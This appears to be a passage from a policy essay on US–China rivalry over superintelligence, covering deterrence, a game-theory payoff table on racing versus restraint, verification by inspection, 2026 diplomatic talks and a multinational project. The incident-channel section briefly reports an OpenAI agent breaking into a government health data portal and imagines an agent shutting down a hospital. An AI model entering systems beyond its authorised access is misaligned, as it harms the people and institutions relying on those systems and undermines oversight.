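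Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the strategy partly as a way to manage threats that states would probably make anyway. This is a fair reply, because most critics show that sabotage is a poor way to keep the peace, and frightened governments sometimes choose poor methods. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. China's claim to Taiwan, a major source of advanced chips, adds to the danger.

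A national project would therefore probably attract more spying and hacking than companies do now. An open attack on its data centres seems much less likely, though it would be far more destructive.

Mazarr proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and be more open about their own. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI, so that it doesn't fall far behind, and to disperse and protect its data centres. He argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because each could strike back after an attack, not because each kept threatening to strike first. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

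### The race as a choice between two countries

A simple table shows why trust matters so much. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each pair of invented numbers gives A's outcome first and then B's, with higher numbers being better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

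If A expects B to race, A should race too, because it would score 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. If A expects B to hold back, it should also hold back, because it would score 10 by holding back and only 6 by racing. Racing alone scores lower because A might provoke an attack or lose control of its own AI. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

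A cannot be certain what B will do. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is holding back. Racing is then slightly better for A, at 4.2 against 4. Now suppose B admits inspectors who would find a secret project half the time and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 cases, B would be holding back in 40 and running a secret project in 60, and the inspectors would miss 30 of those projects. If they find nothing, the probability that B is holding back rises to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, and A should hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

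Announcing a national project has the opposite effect. B would hold back if it thought A equally likely to race or hold back. But suppose the announcement cuts B's estimate of the chance that A will hold back to 10 per cent. B can now expect 1 on average from holding back and 3.3 from racing. So B races, A takes this as proof that it was right to start, and each ends up with 3 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had held back.

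The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 6, A would need to be more than 75 per cent sure of B's restraint. If it were 12, A should always race, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident that it could build superintelligence safely and escape attack might well choose a value that high. Katzke and Futerman choose a low value because they take the dangers of a race seriously. In a game model by RAND, the outcome also depends on how governments weigh the benefits of being first against the risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use their own model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

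The table also assumes that a country has only one decision-maker. But American companies are already competing to build AGI, and officials in Beijing may not care whether the winner belongs to the state. Cancelling plans for a national project would not persuade them that the United States was holding back unless it also restrained its companies.

### Whether China would hold back

Many supporters of an American project think China will race whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner expects whoever has superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If the Chinese Communist Party would not give up the chance to get such power, and would use it to spread dictatorship, a democracy has to get it first.

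Katzke and Futerman accept that this reasoning could be correct, even though losing control of superintelligence would endanger all of humanity. As in the example of the halted training run, continuing can be safer if China is likely enough to go ahead, but stopping would be safer under an agreement that made this unlikely. Anyone arguing for racing therefore needs evidence that China would continue even if the United States held back and could prove it.

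Outsiders do not have that evidence about China in 2026. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the country "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and do not expect a sudden and serious strategic defeat. They consider using AI widely as important as having the most capable model, and they hope that freely available Chinese models will win influence abroad.

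China is still competing hard, both in espionage and in building models. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a reason for the United States not to fall behind, but a country can want to catch up without wanting to dominate the world.

The evidence about China's aims is limited, because outsiders would struggle to detect a secret Chinese project and the government might be holding back only because it lacks chips. It could also change course quickly, since the party can order companies to pool their resources without asking a legislature. An American project openly aimed at military superiority would give it good reason to do so. If China then raced, as predicted, that would not show it would have raced without the American project.

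### The dialogue on AI

The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, as 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* reported. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to more regular contact. The White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would disclose.

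The channel could still be useful. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, particularly if they expected sabotage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other.

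In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in America. China threatened to retaliate.

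Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account was less specific. Global Times, a state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

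The two governments have discussed dangers they share despite competing with each other. But nothing they have announced limits how powerful an AI either country may build or lets either inspect the other's data centres. In terms of the payoff table, the talks might slightly raise each side's confidence in the other, but neither has yet promised to hold back. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

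Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a narrow agreement. They reason that states find it easiest to control a technology when its military form is easy to recognise and is not yet part of ordinary life. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, and nobody yet depends on its product. But companies also use enormous data centres for commercial models, so inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden training runs from permitted ones. The agreement would also have to define superintelligence, which is harder when the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.

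### A project run by several countries

Several countries could share a project so that no single nation controlled it. Forethought's unfinished note on world government favours this if the first project to build AGI might end up ruling the world. It suggests a group of democracies, because if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. The note does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

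A group of states would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. Other countries might force a single state to share its model weights by threatening war or refusing to sell it essential chip-making equipment. They would be less likely to succeed against an alliance that included the whole supply chain and several armies. China could also find such an alliance more threatening than an American project. Forethought accepts that the countries left out might steal the weights, neglect safety or attack. It wants the members to offer those countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise would be enough for a state that thinks its survival is at stake.

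The members would also have to agree on how to divide the votes. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought therefore suggests giving each country a fixed voting weight under a temporary agreement, which the members would renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. But a board that already controlled superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate, and the member governments might no longer be able to force it to.

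Citizens would have less influence over this board than over a national project. They could vote out their own government, but not the other governments on the board, and each government could blame the rest for an unpopular decision. Requiring every member to approve the most dangerous steps would give each national parliament more influence through its own government, but it would also slow decisions.

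None of this would make the project accountable to people in China. Giving their government a vote would help, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Supporters of a democratic project also fear the Chinese government more than any other, so they are unlikely to want to share control of superintelligence with it. An agreement to hold back would avoid sharing control, but each country would still have to check that the other was complying.
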